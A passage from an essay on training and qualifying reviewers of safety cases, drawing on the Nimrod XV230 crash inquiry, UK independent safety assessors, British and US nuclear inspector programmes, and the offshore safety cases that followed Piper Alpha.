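Methods for reviewing safety cases have also had little testing. In a 2016 report for NASA, *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Holloway examined 12 techniques for calculating how much confidence a safety argument deserves. Only two came with any empirical assessment. The others were usually presented with an example in which the calculation produced a plausible answer. Graydon and Holloway looked for examples that produced implausible answers, altering the original examples where possible, and found them for nine of the 12 techniques.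 They warn that decision-makers may trust a bad number because the calculation looks rigorous.

### Why referee training did so little

The BMJ training may have been too short. Schroter and colleagues suspected this, and suggested something between a one-day workshop and a year's postgraduate course. The Berlin course was in that range and got better results, though it had no comparison group. The Air Force technicians who caught up with far more experienced colleagues had spent 20 to 25 hours on their simulator. But length can't be the whole explanation. The physical therapy students' intensive training took about eight hours, not much longer than the BMJ workshop, and beginners at chick sexing improved greatly after a minute of reading.

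The content of the training seems to matter more. The BMJ workshop spent part of its day on what editors want, and had to prepare referees for anything that can go wrong in a randomised trial. The more successful training gave beginners a short list of specific things to look for, let them practise on real examples and told them what they had got wrong. The results may differ partly because of what was measured, since it is easier to teach someone to agree with an expert on a defined question than to find an error nobody has mentioned. A safety course built on defined questions would have the same advantage, but it would leave out problems its designers had not thought of, which could include the fire door.

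Finding flaws may also be several separate skills rather than one general skill. A referee who learns to spot biased assignment may be no better at spotting a misleading outcome, just as an auditor can be good with debts but poor at detecting fraud. The BMJ trial is a mild test of this, because the workshop taught referees to appraise randomised trials and all the test papers were randomised trials. The referees improved only slightly even on the kind of study they had been trained to appraise.

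Researchers have hardly tested whether the narrower training carries over to other subjects. Da Costa and colleagues adapted their rules to physical therapy for knee pain, tested the students on trials of that therapy, and recommend tailoring the rules to each new field. If training works because the rules are specific, someone who understands each new kind of system has to write new rules for it. An organisation could find out how far the rules carry over by training reviewers on hospital robots and then testing them on both robots and insulin pumps. If the reviewers improved only on the robots, people designing a course for reviewers of frontier AI could not reuse much from courses about older technology.

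## The Nimrod aircraft: experienced reviewers who missed the hazard

Hardly anyone has run trials on safety reviewers, so much of the evidence about how they work comes from accident inquiries. On 2 September 2006, RAF Nimrod XV230, a reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire in mid-air over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. The government asked Charles Haddon-Cave, a leading aviation barrister, to investigate, and he published *The Nimrod Review* (2009) after two years' work. XV230 had a safety case that was completed only the year before the crash, and two other organisations had signed off the manufacturer's part of it.

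### A hot pipe beside a fuel tank

The Nimrod had a duct that carried air at 400°C or more through a bay low in the fuselage, right beside a fuel tank. Some of the hot metal was exposed because the insulation was frayed or inadequate. The danger grew in stages as engineers fitted the original duct in about 1969, added a second in about 1979, and installed permanent equipment for refuelling in flight in about 1989.

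XV230 had just refuelled when the fire started. Fuel had most likely overflowed, collected in the bay and touched the hot metal. The crew couldn't reach the fire, and the bay had no automatic extinguisher. The pilot of another aircraft saw the Nimrod explode six minutes after the first fire warning.

Understanding this hazard did not require 30 years in aviation. Haddon-Cave wrote that good engineers would find it "extremely unusual" to put an exposed source of ignition next to a possible source of fuel without special protection. *DesCert* (2022), a report on designing software so that it is easier to certify, makes the same criticism of the safety case, saying that it overlooked the simple requirement to keep fuel away from anything that could light it.

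### How the case came to be accepted

Regulations introduced in 2002 required safety cases for military aircraft, including those already in service. BAE Systems, whose predecessor companies had fitted the ducts and the refuelling equipment, carried out the first two phases of the Nimrod safety case, and the Ministry of Defence team that managed the fleet carried out the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. The work lasted from 2001 to 2005 and cost £400,000, according to Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*.

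According to the review's executive summary, reprinted in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, BAE's engineers listed the fire hazard as Hazard H73 but never properly assessed it. They left 40% of all the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", and H73 was both. At handover meetings in 2004, BAE gave the impression that the job was complete and deliberately did not disclose how much was unfinished.

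The ministry's team did not read BAE's reports carefully, and QinetiQ signed off the work without having read any of them. QinetiQ had sent someone poorly briefed to the critical meeting, and its representatives asked no intelligent questions. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, a speech to nuclear engineers, Haddon-Cave (2017) recalled that the sign-off took place "during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon".

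The ministry's team then had to deal with the open hazards itself, and it rated H73 "Tolerable". In November 2004, before the case was finished, a hot air duct ruptured on another Nimrod. Haddon-Cave thought this should have been a "wake up call". Nobody had asked the crews and engineers at the Nimrods' home base to help with the case, and very few of them knew it existed.

### Training, experience, time or independence

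Haddon-Cave concluded that "proper skill, care and attention" in drawing up the safety case would have prevented the crash. A course can teach skill, but several of the worst failures were due to a lack of care and attention.

The unread reports are the clearest example, because QinetiQ's staff did not need training to know that they should read a document before approving it. They would not have needed much expertise to find the problem in the reports either, since many of the open hazards carried only a vague note that "further work" was required. The beginners who checked medical papers with an online checklist had a harder task than counting open hazards. Haddon-Cave called QinetiQ's approach "fundamentally lax and compliant".

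QinetiQ was already a separate company with "independent" in the title of its role, though more independence might still have helped. It had never clarified what the role involved, and the ministry's team had not properly appointed a safety adviser to audit the case. A clear duty to read everything, and to refuse to sign if anything was missing, would have helped more than the title. Independence mattered differently at BAE, which was assessing designs it had inherited. According to The Independent's *10 named and shamed over Nimrod crash*, Haddon-Cave found that BAE's chief airworthiness engineer hoped the project would bring the company new business. Someone who wasn't seeking new business might have been more willing to tell the ministry that the work was unfinished.

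Inexperience probably contributed to the "Tolerable" rating. The head of the air vehicle section had handed the whole project to a civilian safety manager who, Haddon-Cave found, was too inexperienced to run it and had little or no supervision. Training, or working beside a more skilled engineer who checked his ratings, might have changed how the manager rated H73. But Haddon-Cave criticised him most seriously for covering up his mistakes after realising that he had overlooked things, which a course in hazard analysis would not have fixed.

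Seniority did not prevent mistakes either. Haddon-Cave wrote that BAE's chief airworthiness engineer "underestimated the nature of the task and overestimated his own abilities". This looks like fractionated expertise, since someone can know a great deal about airworthiness and still be poor at assembling a safety case for a 30-year-old aircraft.

It is less clear whether more time would have helped. BAE's work was rushed, although the whole project took four years. The leader of the ministry's team had too many other things to do. In the review's chapter *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)*, Haddon-Cave describes how the logistics organisation had to cut its costs by 20% while supporting wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. The team leader said that his superiors sometimes failed to supervise him, and that he felt "abandoned" when the ministry removed a layer of airworthiness authority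 above him. Haddon-Cave thought these pressures went "some way to explaining (whilst not excusing)" the failures of the team leader and his deputy. With fewer targets to meet, they might have read the reports. But in the same chapter Haddon-Cave quotes a former senior officer who said that by 2004 people got ahead by controlling their budgets rather than by looking after airworthiness, so the two men might have spent any spare time on budgets too.

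The crews and engineers knew how people actually flew and repaired the aircraft, so they could have supplied experience that the authors lacked. But they might not have warned of the danger, because Nimrods had leaked fuel in the 1970s and 1980s and people had come to treat this as normal.

### An aircraft that was "safe anyway"

Haddon-Cave found a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. This assumption helps explain these failures, because when people are already sure an aircraft is safe, checking its safety case becomes a formality and reading it hardly seems urgent.

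The record was much weaker evidence than it seemed. If nothing relevant had changed, thirty years without a fire of this kind would show, at 95% confidence, only that such fires happened less than about once every ten years across the fleet. But the permanent refuelling equipment dated from about 1989, so at the handover in 2004 the relevant record covered about 15 years, enough to show only that they happened less than about once every five years. The aircraft were also getting older, and the RAF had been using them more heavily since the late 1990s.

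*A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) uses a similar argument as an example of faulty reasoning, in which someone concludes that a small drone is safe because its last 100 flights went well.

The careless reviewer described earlier, whose systems happen not to fail, becomes confident for the same reason. With the Nimrod, whole organisations made the mistake together and could easily take each other's confidence as confirmation. In *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety*, Haddon-Cave (2013) compared their mistake with the "success-engendered optimism" at NASA before the loss of the space shuttle Columbia.

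The Nimrod team had also received a warning from people closer to the aircraft. An official review in 1998 reported falling experience, too few staff and a growing threat to safety. Officials dismissed its concerns as "uninformed, crew-room level, emotive comment lacking substantive evidence and focus".

### What Haddon-Cave recommended

Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but rename them "Risk Cases", so that nobody would start by assuming the aircraft was safe. He thought they should be short, easy to understand and focused on the most serious risks. He wanted the regulator and the armed services to write them instead of paying industry, and to give the people who fly and maintain the aircraft a major role.

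Haddon-Cave also recommended a new regulator with enough competent staff, and a personnel strategy to rebuild specialist engineering skills, especially in safety. In his 2017 speech, he endorsed a warning from the safety engineer Tim Kelly that a safety case needs one person who can write it and another who can challenge its assumptions, and that the second skill is too often missing. He also cited evidence from the inquiry into the 1999 Ladbroke Grove rail crash, where a former railway inspector said that auditors followed paper trails and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate. The inspector thought this might be partly because they lacked skill, and partly because they believed that checking compliance was the whole job. Training could improve their skill, but their job would also have to include judging whether the safety case was adequate.

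The same is true of the "questioning culture" that Haddon-Cave wanted, in which people ask "What if?" and "Can you show me?" A beginner can quickly learn those questions. But he found that the ministry rewarded conformity and discouraged awkward questions, so a reviewer who asked them would also have needed her superiors' support.

### What the ministry changed

The ministry accepted 80 of the 84 recommendations, according to Haddon-Cave's statement *Nimrod Review* (December 2009). Its main change was to create the Military Aviation Authority, with an independent body to audit air safety (*MOD announces new Air Safety Authorty*, 2009). The new authority does not decide whether an aircraft is safe to enter service. In *Ministers should always be ultimately accountable*, Blackburn quotes the Defence Secretary as saying that the service chiefs must keep that responsibility, and objects that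 the reforms did not seem to hold ministers directly accountable for another disaster.

The Military Aviation Authority's manual, *MASSC Issue 3*, still uses the name "safety case". It makes the operator responsible for identifying and managing the risks, whereas Haddon-Cave wanted the regulator to own the document. The manual's arrangement may be better for review, because a regulator that owns a safety case judges its own work.

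A paper from the AAPWG, a military working group on ageing aircraft, now also advises that an aircraft that has been modified or in service for some time will probably need a fresh check of the whole aircraft for hazards caused by where its parts are located. A reviewer who followed that advice on a Nimrod would have had a good chance of noticing a hot duct beside a fuel tank. The advice gives reviewers something definite to look for, unlike the ministry's general call for "Suitably Qualified and Experienced Persons".

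### Objections from those blamed

BAE objected that the cause of the accident "will never finally be determined", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*. The objection was fair, because most of the wreckage disappeared and investigators could identify only the most probable source of the fuel. But Haddon-Cave had no doubt that the hot duct ignited the fuel, and BAE had left the hazards open regardless of the fuel's source. BAE accepted full responsibility for failing to follow its own procedures and apologised in its *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230* (2009). QinetiQ said at first only that it needed time to digest the report and would try to learn from it.

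The ministry also apologised. In a response quoted by aviationnews.eu, it said it had already made a number of the improvements Haddon-Cave proposed, though he went further on the independence of regulators and auditors.

The leader of the ministry's team told the inquest that they would not have passed the Nimrod as safe to fly if they had known then what they knew now, according to a BBC report reposted in the forum thread *Nimrod crash in Afghanistan Tech/Info/Discussion (NOT condolences)*. Haddon-Cave had the advantage of knowing before he opened the safety case that H73 was the hazard that mattered, while the team had it on a long list. That makes the mistaken rating more understandable, but it doesn't excuse QinetiQ, whose staff had not read the reports.

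### How much one disaster can show

The Nimrod example shows that a safety case can pass through three organisations, senior engineers and an independent adviser over four years and still leave an obvious hazard in place. It can't show how often this happens or how many accidents better reviewing would prevent.

Haddon-Cave found similar faults in a significant proportion of the ministry's other safety cases. Suppose the ministry had 100 safety cases, reviewers had done a bad job on half of them, and one of the systems crashed. Even if the quality of the review made no difference, there would be a 50% chance that the crash followed a bad review. To find out whether good reviewing helps, someone would have to study the other 99 cases as closely as Haddon-Cave studied the Nimrod's.

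Studying more disasters doesn't solve this problem. The London Review of Books' *Normalisation of deviance* compares the Nimrod with a food poisoning outbreak traced to a butcher whose hazard plan contained false statements and physically impossible claims about how fast meat would cool. The inspectors had missed these too. But people examined the plan because customers had fallen ill, and no one holds an inquiry into a butcher's plan when there is no outbreak.

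Critics cite the Nimrod as evidence that safety cases don't work. *Ethical Assurance* (2021) proposes using similar arguments for the ethics of data-driven technology. It points out that industries produce safety cases so differently that it is hard to tell which features of the case, or of the culture around it, make accidents more or less likely.

Successful reviews occasionally become public. In September 2010, ministry staff checking BAE's safety case for the Nimrod's planned replacement found a hot air pipe close to an uninsulated fuel line, according to a press report reposted in *Nimrod MRA.4*, another forum thread. The staff knew how XV230 had burned, so this may show only that people can learn to spot a hazard that has already killed someone. The evidence for their success is a journalist's quotation from a three-page summary marked "restricted".

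## Independent safety assessors and nuclear inspectors: how reviewers qualify today

When the Ministry of Defence calls for "Suitably Qualified and Experienced Persons", someone has to decide who qualifies. Established industries have worked on this problem for decades. They use courses, supervised work and years of service, in different proportions. They are better at checking that reviewers have completed these than at finding out whether they notice flaws.

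### Independent safety assessors

In UK defence and rail, the outside reviewer of a safety case is often an independent safety assessor. Peter Froome, one of the main writers of the 1991 defence standard that created the role, modelled it with a colleague on their experience during the inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station. Froome (2005) recalls in *Independent Safety Assessment of Safety Arguments* that the committee in charge changed the title from "assessor" to "auditor" late in the drafting. People have been confused ever since about whether the job is to judge the system or check the paperwork. Froome thinks it has to include judging the system, because a careful process can still produce dangerous equipment. The assessor has no veto, and the leader of a defence project can overrule her.

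The Institution of Engineering and Technology publishes the ISA Working Group's *Competency Framework for Independent Safety Assessors (ISAs)* (2013), which comes from a group set up by the institution and three other professional bodies. The group divides competence into three types:

- Technical competence covers analysing hazards, understanding how people decide that a risk is acceptable, auditing, and writing up findings.
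- Behavioural competence covers integrity, interviewing, communication and resisting pressure.
- Knowledge covers the type of system, the law and standards that apply to it, and related fields such as software and human factors.

The working group lists "Making a judgement" under behaviour, along with running meetings and interpersonal skills. It also notes that buyers don't usually specify behavioural competencies when they hire an assessor. A hospital hiring someone to review its robot could therefore follow the framework closely and never ask for evidence of good judgment. Froome instead lists judging a system's safety under auditing skills, next to collecting evidence. The difference matters because organisations tend to teach skills but select people for their character.

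The framework also uses three levels from earlier guidelines. A supervised practitioner knows enough to work under someone more skilled. A practitioner has shown that she can work alone. An expert also understands why things are done as they are, knows how systems have failed, and can work in new situations.

Leaving past failures to the top level is odd, since a beginner could learn a lot about them by reading accident reports for a few weeks. The point about novel situations is harder to address. By this definition, the first hospital robot needs an expert reviewer, but nobody has experience with hospital robots yet. The expert would have to come from another field, and it isn't clear how much of her expertise would apply to hospital robots.

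A candidate can demonstrate competence through projects on her CV, training records, qualifications, published papers, and work on standards or committees. The working group calls training "a useful indicator of competence" but "not sufficient on its own". The other items have much the same weakness, since a project on a CV shows that she reviewed a system but not what she missed. A lead assessor usually needs a higher level of competence and a set number of years in the field or a status such as Chartered Engineer.

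The buyer is supposed to be competent enough to check all this or, if not, to hire a safety adviser. That may help, but a hospital that can't judge an assessor will probably have trouble judging an adviser too.

### Checking an assessor's competence

Froome describes three ways to establish that assessors are competent. They can present their own evidence when they bid for the work, their employer can assess them, or an outside body can. In 2005 the UK had only one scheme run by an outside body, with very few people registered, and Froome reported that all such schemes had difficulties. He expected buyers to rely on the employer's assessment and whatever the assessor could show about the particular job, so most of the evidence would come from people who wanted the contract.

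It doesn't get much easier once she has started. A project team may be reluctant to dismiss a poor assessor in case someone accuses them of interfering with her independence. She in turn may hold back if she thinks the team resents her. Froome's solution is to check how much of the safety argument she has examined.

This is a good test of diligence. The Nimrod's independent adviser, which approved reports that none of its staff had read, would have failed it. But an assessor could pass it by examining every page of the hospital robot's trial log and still not notice that everyone in the trials was standing up.

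Requiring independence can also make experienced assessors harder to find. The people who know most about hospital robots may work for a rival manufacturer, and Froome accepts that a company can reasonably refuse to show its secrets to a competitor. He prefers teams of assessors for most projects because members can check each other's work and bring different specialities. The working group also wants the team as a whole to have the competence the job needs. A hospital could therefore pair an experienced assessor who has never worked on a ward with a nurse, even if the nurse has never read a safety case.

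### Nuclear inspectors in Britain

Inspectors at the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) visit Britain's nuclear sites and assess their safety cases. An inspector's legal powers come from a warrant, and new inspectors can hold a limited warrant before they get a full one.

ONR recruits some people who already know the work. In *Help shape the safe future of the UK's nuclear industry*, an advert for a human factors job, ONR asks for experience with safety assessments and safety cases. It has also planned to train people from the beginning. ONR's *HR director features in Nuclear Institute's journal* (2019) describes a five-year apprenticeship combining a degree, work at the regulator and industry placements. Apprentices could then join the graduate programme and move through two more kinds of role before becoming inspectors, so this route would take well over five years.

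ONR runs a series of in-person courses for new security inspectors during their first 12 months, according to a job advert. The regulatory and legal part of its training prospectus lists seven courses that every inspector must take to get a full warrant (ONR, 2023). Five cover law, investigation and enforcement, one covers regulating effectively, and one covers staying safe on site.

Two of ONR's courses on assessing safety cases are "foundation" training, which it uses to help inspectors move from a limited to a full warrant. They explain how assessment works and the main technical principles behind it. ONR recommends, but does not require, a workshop on writing a balanced assessment report and a "masterclass" where inspectors spend a day debating several assessments and looking for lessons.

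The emphasis on law is reasonable, because a warrant gives inspectors legal powers that could do real harm if misused. ONR also has separate technical courses, and it can hire people who are already good engineers. But under this approach, inspectors learn much of the skill of finding flaws in their previous jobs and from colleagues.

An ONR inspector has to pass an oral examination to get a full warrant and attend a legal update every five years to keep it. ONR's course descriptions include other compulsory refreshers, on investigation and on safety during site visits, but none on assessing safety cases. They don't give a usual time for reaching a full warrant.

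### Inspectors and reviewers in the United States

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) is more explicit about time. Under the NRC's *Qualification Program for Reactor Inspectors* (2025), a new inspector has 24 months to complete these steps:

1. She takes basic training. Her supervisor then certifies that she can carry out small parts of an inspection under close supervision.
2. She takes more advanced courses and does supervised work in her speciality. The pass mark in most written exams is 70%.
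3. A board of at least three people questions her, usually for about two hours. Her own supervisor can't chair it.
4. A senior manager certifies her to work independently.

The NRC tells boards to ask few purely technical questions and to use scenarios instead, to see how a candidate would apply what she knows. It also has them check that she understands and appreciates its values, such as integrity and openness. That makes sense for someone who will deal with a power company's staff on her own. But a two-hour conversation partly tests whether someone talks like an inspector, and the sociologist Harry Collins passed a similar test among physicists without being able to do their work.

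The NRC uses a newer system for resident inspectors, who are based at a power plant. Its *Resident Inspector Technical Proficiency Training and Qualification Journal and Instructions for Completion* (2025) requires only a few courses. Instead, the candidate practises a list of tasks with a mentor, such as reading the operators' logs and picking out entries that need a follow-up question. When she thinks she can do a task alone, she asks for an assessment. The mentor watches, records either "met standards" or "not ready yet", and explains why.

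A trainee inspector becomes an apprentice once her branch chief has watched her work at a plant and approved her. She then does the everyday work independently while a senior inspector teaches her the harder parts. She receives the scenarios for her final assessment 30 to 45 days ahead and must decide how to respond to them. The board members assess her separately before discussing their judgments.

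This is an apprenticeship much like the one at Los Alamos. The NRC built it by asking two groups of successful senior inspectors and recently qualified ones to break the job down into tasks. No task requires a set amount of practice, so a quick learner or someone with relevant experience can move on sooner. But the candidates, like any apprentices, can pick up their mentors' blind spots. The NRC gives mentors shared notes to keep their assessments consistent, which should make the system fairer but won't reveal what all the mentors overlook.

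The NRC's technical reviewers examine applications rather than plants, so their work is closer to reviewing a safety case. According to the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Qualification Programs* (2025), they normally qualify through study, classes, on-the-job training and an oral board. But the rules also allow the NRC to qualify someone "without any further activity" on the basis of previous experience, if the person's branch chief first reviews their knowledge and a more senior manager approves.

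According to the NRC's *IMC 1248, Appendix A*, which covers people who review licences for radioactive materials, reviewers apply the agency's safety policy and refer questions about the policy itself to management. They still judge whether an applicant's plans are safe, but they don't have to decide alone how safe the plans need to be. Experience gives the worst feedback on that decision, so it makes sense not to leave it entirely to individual reviewers. Managers don't get better feedback on it, but they can at least apply the same standard to everyone.

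### What the qualifications measure

| Route | Taught knowledge | Supervised practice | Years served or earlier experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK independent safety assessor | Safety methods, auditing, law and standards | Work under a practitioner or expert at the first level | Often a set number of years for a lead assessor, or a status such as Chartered Engineer |
| ONR inspector | Courses, mainly in law and regulation, and an oral examination | A period on a limited warrant | Some jobs require experience with safety cases |
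| NRC inspector | Courses and written exams | Limited inspections under close supervision, or tasks with a mentor | Earlier experience can replace parts of the programme |
| NRC technical reviewer | Self-study and classes | Training on the job | Earlier experience can replace the rest of the programme |

Written exams test whether a candidate knows the rules and methods. Mentors and boards judge whether she works and reasons in ways that experienced people approve of. Everyone involved then assumes that she will notice what is missing from a safety case none of them has seen.

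The NRC checks whether its inspector training works by looking at board results and feedback from staff. If the boards became more lenient, more candidates would pass and the training would seem to have improved. To find out whether it had, the NRC would need to know what its new inspectors were finding and missing.

The inspector general's audit shows how readily people accept experience in place of proof of qualification. The auditors looked for the qualification records of 148 staff whose jobs required them and found 85 in the main record systems. Managers supplied another 15. Of the rest, 41 people were still in training, and nobody could produce records for the other seven. The auditors declined to give an opinion on whether those seven were qualified, because the seven had years of technical experience. They may well have been excellent at their jobs, but the qualification was meant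 to establish whether they were.

The NRC has agreed to fix its record-keeping. In January 2026 it told its Office of the Inspector General that it was building a central system to track qualifications and aimed to revise its main qualification programmes by September. This should make it much easier to find out who is qualified, but not to judge how well a qualification prepares someone for the work.

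Froome and the working group offer no evidence that qualified assessors find more faults than unqualified ones, or agree with each other more often. The inspector general's audit covered records, so it didn't test this either. Qualification could still help a lot, and it would be surprising if two years of courses and supervised inspections taught people nothing. But the training is expensive, so the size of the benefit matters, and a trial like the one on journal referees could measure it.

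Another American scheme could provide a cheaper comparison of training and experience. People who want to inspect boilers and similar equipment in service normally need five credit points for education and experience. The National Board's *NB-380, Inservice Inspector Training Program* lets them complete a programme of practical tasks and courses instead, so the Board has inspectors who qualified each way. Researchers could give both groups the same damaged boilers and count the faults they found. The groups might differ in other ways, since people choose their route, but the result would still be more informative than comparing their CVs.

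### What practitioners think of their own judgment

For *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024) interviewed 19 people who had written or reviewed assurance cases, which are arguments that a system has some important quality, usually safety but sometimes another, such as security. The participants had worked in assurance for an average of 16 years. They came from the researchers' professional networks, so they may not be typical.

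All 19 respondents relied on someone reviewing the case. Twelve had used defeaters, and nine had used checklists. Only five described going through the argument step by step and asking whether each claim followed from the ones below it. Others may have done this without mentioning it, because the questions were open-ended. This step-by-step check is the most teachable part of the job, and anyone setting up a course would want to know how many experienced reviewers skip it.

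One participant thought that people in the field trusted peer review too much. Another worked for a company that had written a safety case for every release of its product. When the team began looking for reasons to doubt their own argument, they found about 25 problems they had missed, around half of them hard to fix. This is one person's recollection, and a second careful reading might have found some of the problems anyway. But the team presumably hadn't become much more experienced in the meantime. They had changed how they read, which a beginner can also learn to do.

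A drawback of looking for doubts is that nobody knows when to stop. Participants contrasted it with older methods of analysing failures, which have rules for deciding when the work is finished. Knowing when to stop may be one of the things a reviewer still has to learn from someone more experienced.

The participants were not especially confident in their assessments. Nine worried that their judgments were subjective, and nine wondered how anyone could tell whether an assessment should be trusted. Most disliked methods that calculate confidence as a number, and only two had used one on a real system. Twelve complained of inadequate guidance or training material, and one pointed out that engineering degrees don't usually cover the subject. So some of what people now learn through experience may take years only because nobody has taught it.

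Diemert and colleagues also measured their own consistency, which is a good habit for reviewers to copy. Two of them separately labelled each passage of the interviews by topic. They agreed on an average of 57% of the detailed labels for each passage at first, and on 97% after discussing their differences. The discussion may have corrected mistakes, or one person may have given in to the other. If a review panel reports only its final verdict, nobody can see how much its members disagreed at first. Asking each member to write down her doubts before the meeting would record that disagreement with very little effort.

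Other practitioners have complained of a shortage of experienced people. For *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018), Cheng, Goodrum and colleagues interviewed nine people, including two who assess systems for a US certifying agency. The participants said that writing a convincing safety argument takes special skills and a lot of experience, and that these skills are harder to acquire because the work is sensitive and companies share few real examples. Four called for more sharing of knowledge, for example by publishing successful cases.

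They were talking mainly about writing safety cases, but trainee reviewers need real examples at least as much. Companies might therefore be able to ease part of the shortage fairly quickly by releasing old cases, perhaps with the sensitive details removed. Cases that turned out to be wrong would be the most useful, but companies have the least reason to release them.

### Is certification worth having?

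A certificate helps people who can't judge a reviewer themselves. The hospital with the robot would no longer need an adviser to help it choose an assessor. Certification also sets a minimum standard, so that nobody reviews a safety case without knowing the law or the usual ways of analysing hazards. Outsiders can check whether reviewers meet that standard. In 2023 the NRC's inspector general reported that resident inspectors in one region had been inspecting storage sites for spent nuclear fuel without the proper qualifications. That finding would have been impossible if qualification had depended only on colleagues' opinions.

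One objection to certification is that it rewards whatever is easy to record. Credentials of that kind hardly predicted the quality of journal referees' reviews. If employers pay for certificates, reviewers have a reason to take courses and accumulate years of service, whether or not these help them find flaws. Certification can also keep out capable people. A rule requiring ten years in the field would exclude everyone in a field that is three years old. Accepting ten years in any field would let in people whose experience might not be relevant.

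A certificate may also cover more than its holder is good at. The NRC reduces this problem by running separate qualification programmes for different kinds of inspector, such as fire protection and cybersecurity specialists. An inspector who permanently changes speciality has two years to meet the new requirements, with credit for any that overlap. A 2021 audit found that initial qualification could take more than two years for people who check how plants keep track of nuclear material, and that the NRC had no plan for qualifying them faster in an emergency.

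I think most of these objections are about what certificates test. The NRC already has a better model for the people who examine reactor operators. A candidate must run a complete operating test while an experienced examiner watches and assesses her, so she qualifies partly by doing the job. A body that certifies safety reviewers could similarly give each candidate an unfamiliar case with known flaws and a sound one. It would need a steady supply of new cases, because candidates would soon tell each other where the flaws were.

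## Offshore platforms after Piper Alpha: a regulator with no experienced reviewers

All these ways of qualifying reviewers need people who are already qualified, to act as mentors, sit on boards and sign certificates. In the early 1990s, Britain's new offshore safety regulator had to start without them. It had never reviewed a safety case, and it had two years to review more than 200 of them for oil and gas installations.

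The cases were a response to the Piper Alpha disaster of 6 July 1988, when explosions and fire destroyed a North Sea production platform and 167 men died. The platform's managers had not dealt properly with weaknesses in the permit system for dangerous work, problems with the equipment for drenching fires, or emergency training, according to a speech reported in Oil & Gas Journal's *Watching the World U.K. safety cases*. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, published 106 recommendations in November 1990. He wanted companies to submit a safety case for every installation, and a single regulator to decide whether to accept it.

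The government gave the job to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which already regulated factories, mines and nuclear sites. Regulations introduced in 1992 required companies to submit safety cases for all existing installations by 30 November 1993. After 30 November 1995, companies could not legally operate an installation unless HSE had accepted its case.

### Borrowed experts

HSE set up its Offshore Safety Division in April 1991 with about 100 staff. Its first head, Tony Barrell, planned to have about 400 by 1994, and the government promised to raise annual funding from £13 million to £35 million, as Barrell (1992) reported in *Control of Major Hazards Offshore*. Other parts of HSE had lent the division ten people by July 1991, according to the parliamentary record, Hansard (1991). They included three mines inspectors, two factory inspectors and a nuclear inspector. An agricultural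 inspector came as training manager.

By January 1992 the division had 82 inspectors. Hansard (1992) records that 39 had transferred from the Department of Energy, the previous offshore regulator, and 25 from elsewhere in HSE. Another 19 were new recruits, and one of the transferred inspectors had since retired. The division expected to need about 200 inspectors by April 1994.

Each group knew part of the job. The Department of Energy's inspectors knew offshore platforms, but they had largely checked whether companies followed detailed rules. In *Nearing The "Sunny Uplands" of Robens' Self Regulation*, Allison (1995), who had succeeded Barrell, called the move from "almost a tick-list approach" to professional judgment a sea change.

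HSE's own staff had experience assessing safety reports from onshore chemical plants. But Barrell pointed out that those reports only had to provide information. An offshore case had to demonstrate that the safety arrangements were adequate, and HSE had to accept or reject it. So the onshore work prepared them better for weighing evidence than for deciding whether to accept a case.

Some people had worked on safety cases in other industries. Mike Baily, who joined the division in 1992, had managed the writing and assessment of safety cases in the nuclear industry.

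### Learning from the first cases

HSE divided each safety case among specialists, and a case manager recommended whether to accept it. Hudson (1994) described the process from inside HSE in *New Safety Rules Challenge U.K. Operators, Regulators*. Dividing the review this way makes sense if expertise is fractionated, because an electrical engineer can judge a platform's emergency power supply without being able to judge the whole platform.

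The risk is that nobody examines how the parts fit together. Hudson found this problem at many companies, where different people had written different sections and the safety cases often failed to connect the hazards to the calculated risks and the planned improvements. HSE's specialists could have missed the same gaps, so a lot depended on the case manager.

HSE published its guide to the assessment process in November 1993, the month the safety cases were due, so it had to write the guide before it had much experience of assessing them. With the industry's agreement, it then chose 64 cases to assess early. Every company had one of its cases assessed this way and could apply the lessons to its others before HSE examined those in detail. This was especially useful for mobile drilling rigs, many of which were very similar. Allison thought the early assessments had helped to speed up the work.

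The assessors also had to learn how much to ask. Hudson admitted that they had been "overassessing" and sometimes duplicating each other's work. They had sent companies so many formal queries, called issue notes, that they caused confusion and "a plethora of paperwork". They began to discuss problems by phone or in meetings first, and sent a note only if that didn't settle the matter. HSE corrected this mistake within about a year, probably because both sides could see the excess paperwork, which was much easier to notice than a missed hazard would have been.

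Public records contain little about how HSE trained its assessors. In 1991 a minister told Parliament only that the amount of training would depend on how many inspectors HSE recruited and on their backgrounds. Hudson mentioned workshops that helped assessors understand their roles and suggest improvements to the process. Neither said how new assessors learned to find flaws, or whether anyone tested that skill.

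### What the assessors found and missed

By March 1995 the assessors had sent 588 notes about problems that might prevent a safety case from being accepted, according to HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995). HSE examined the notes for a small number of cases and found that about 10% had led to tangible safety improvements. Companies had answered the rest by clarifying their argument or supplying more information.

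Some of the improvements were substantial. One company replaced six mooring lines on a floating platform, and another agreed to protect the route to a rig's lifeboats from heat. The major changes cost from about £10,000 to £8 million. The 10% figure may also understate the effect of review, because companies probably took more care when they knew that HSE would examine their work. But it doesn't measure how many problems the assessors overlooked.

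HSE discovered one serious mistake after accepting a case. The company had relied on the platform's original drawings to argue that the pressure from an explosion could escape, but years of modifications and new equipment had made those drawings out of date. Hudson gave this as an example of what HSE was learning from inspections after acceptance.

About 45% of the notes in HSE's sample concerned engineering and 40% concerned hazards and risk calculations. Only 15% concerned management, although bad management had been a large part of the problem on Piper Alpha. The assessors may have raised the problems they were best at recognising. Someone reading a document can also spot a pump without a backup more easily than a permit system that nobody follows.

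### The rush to finish

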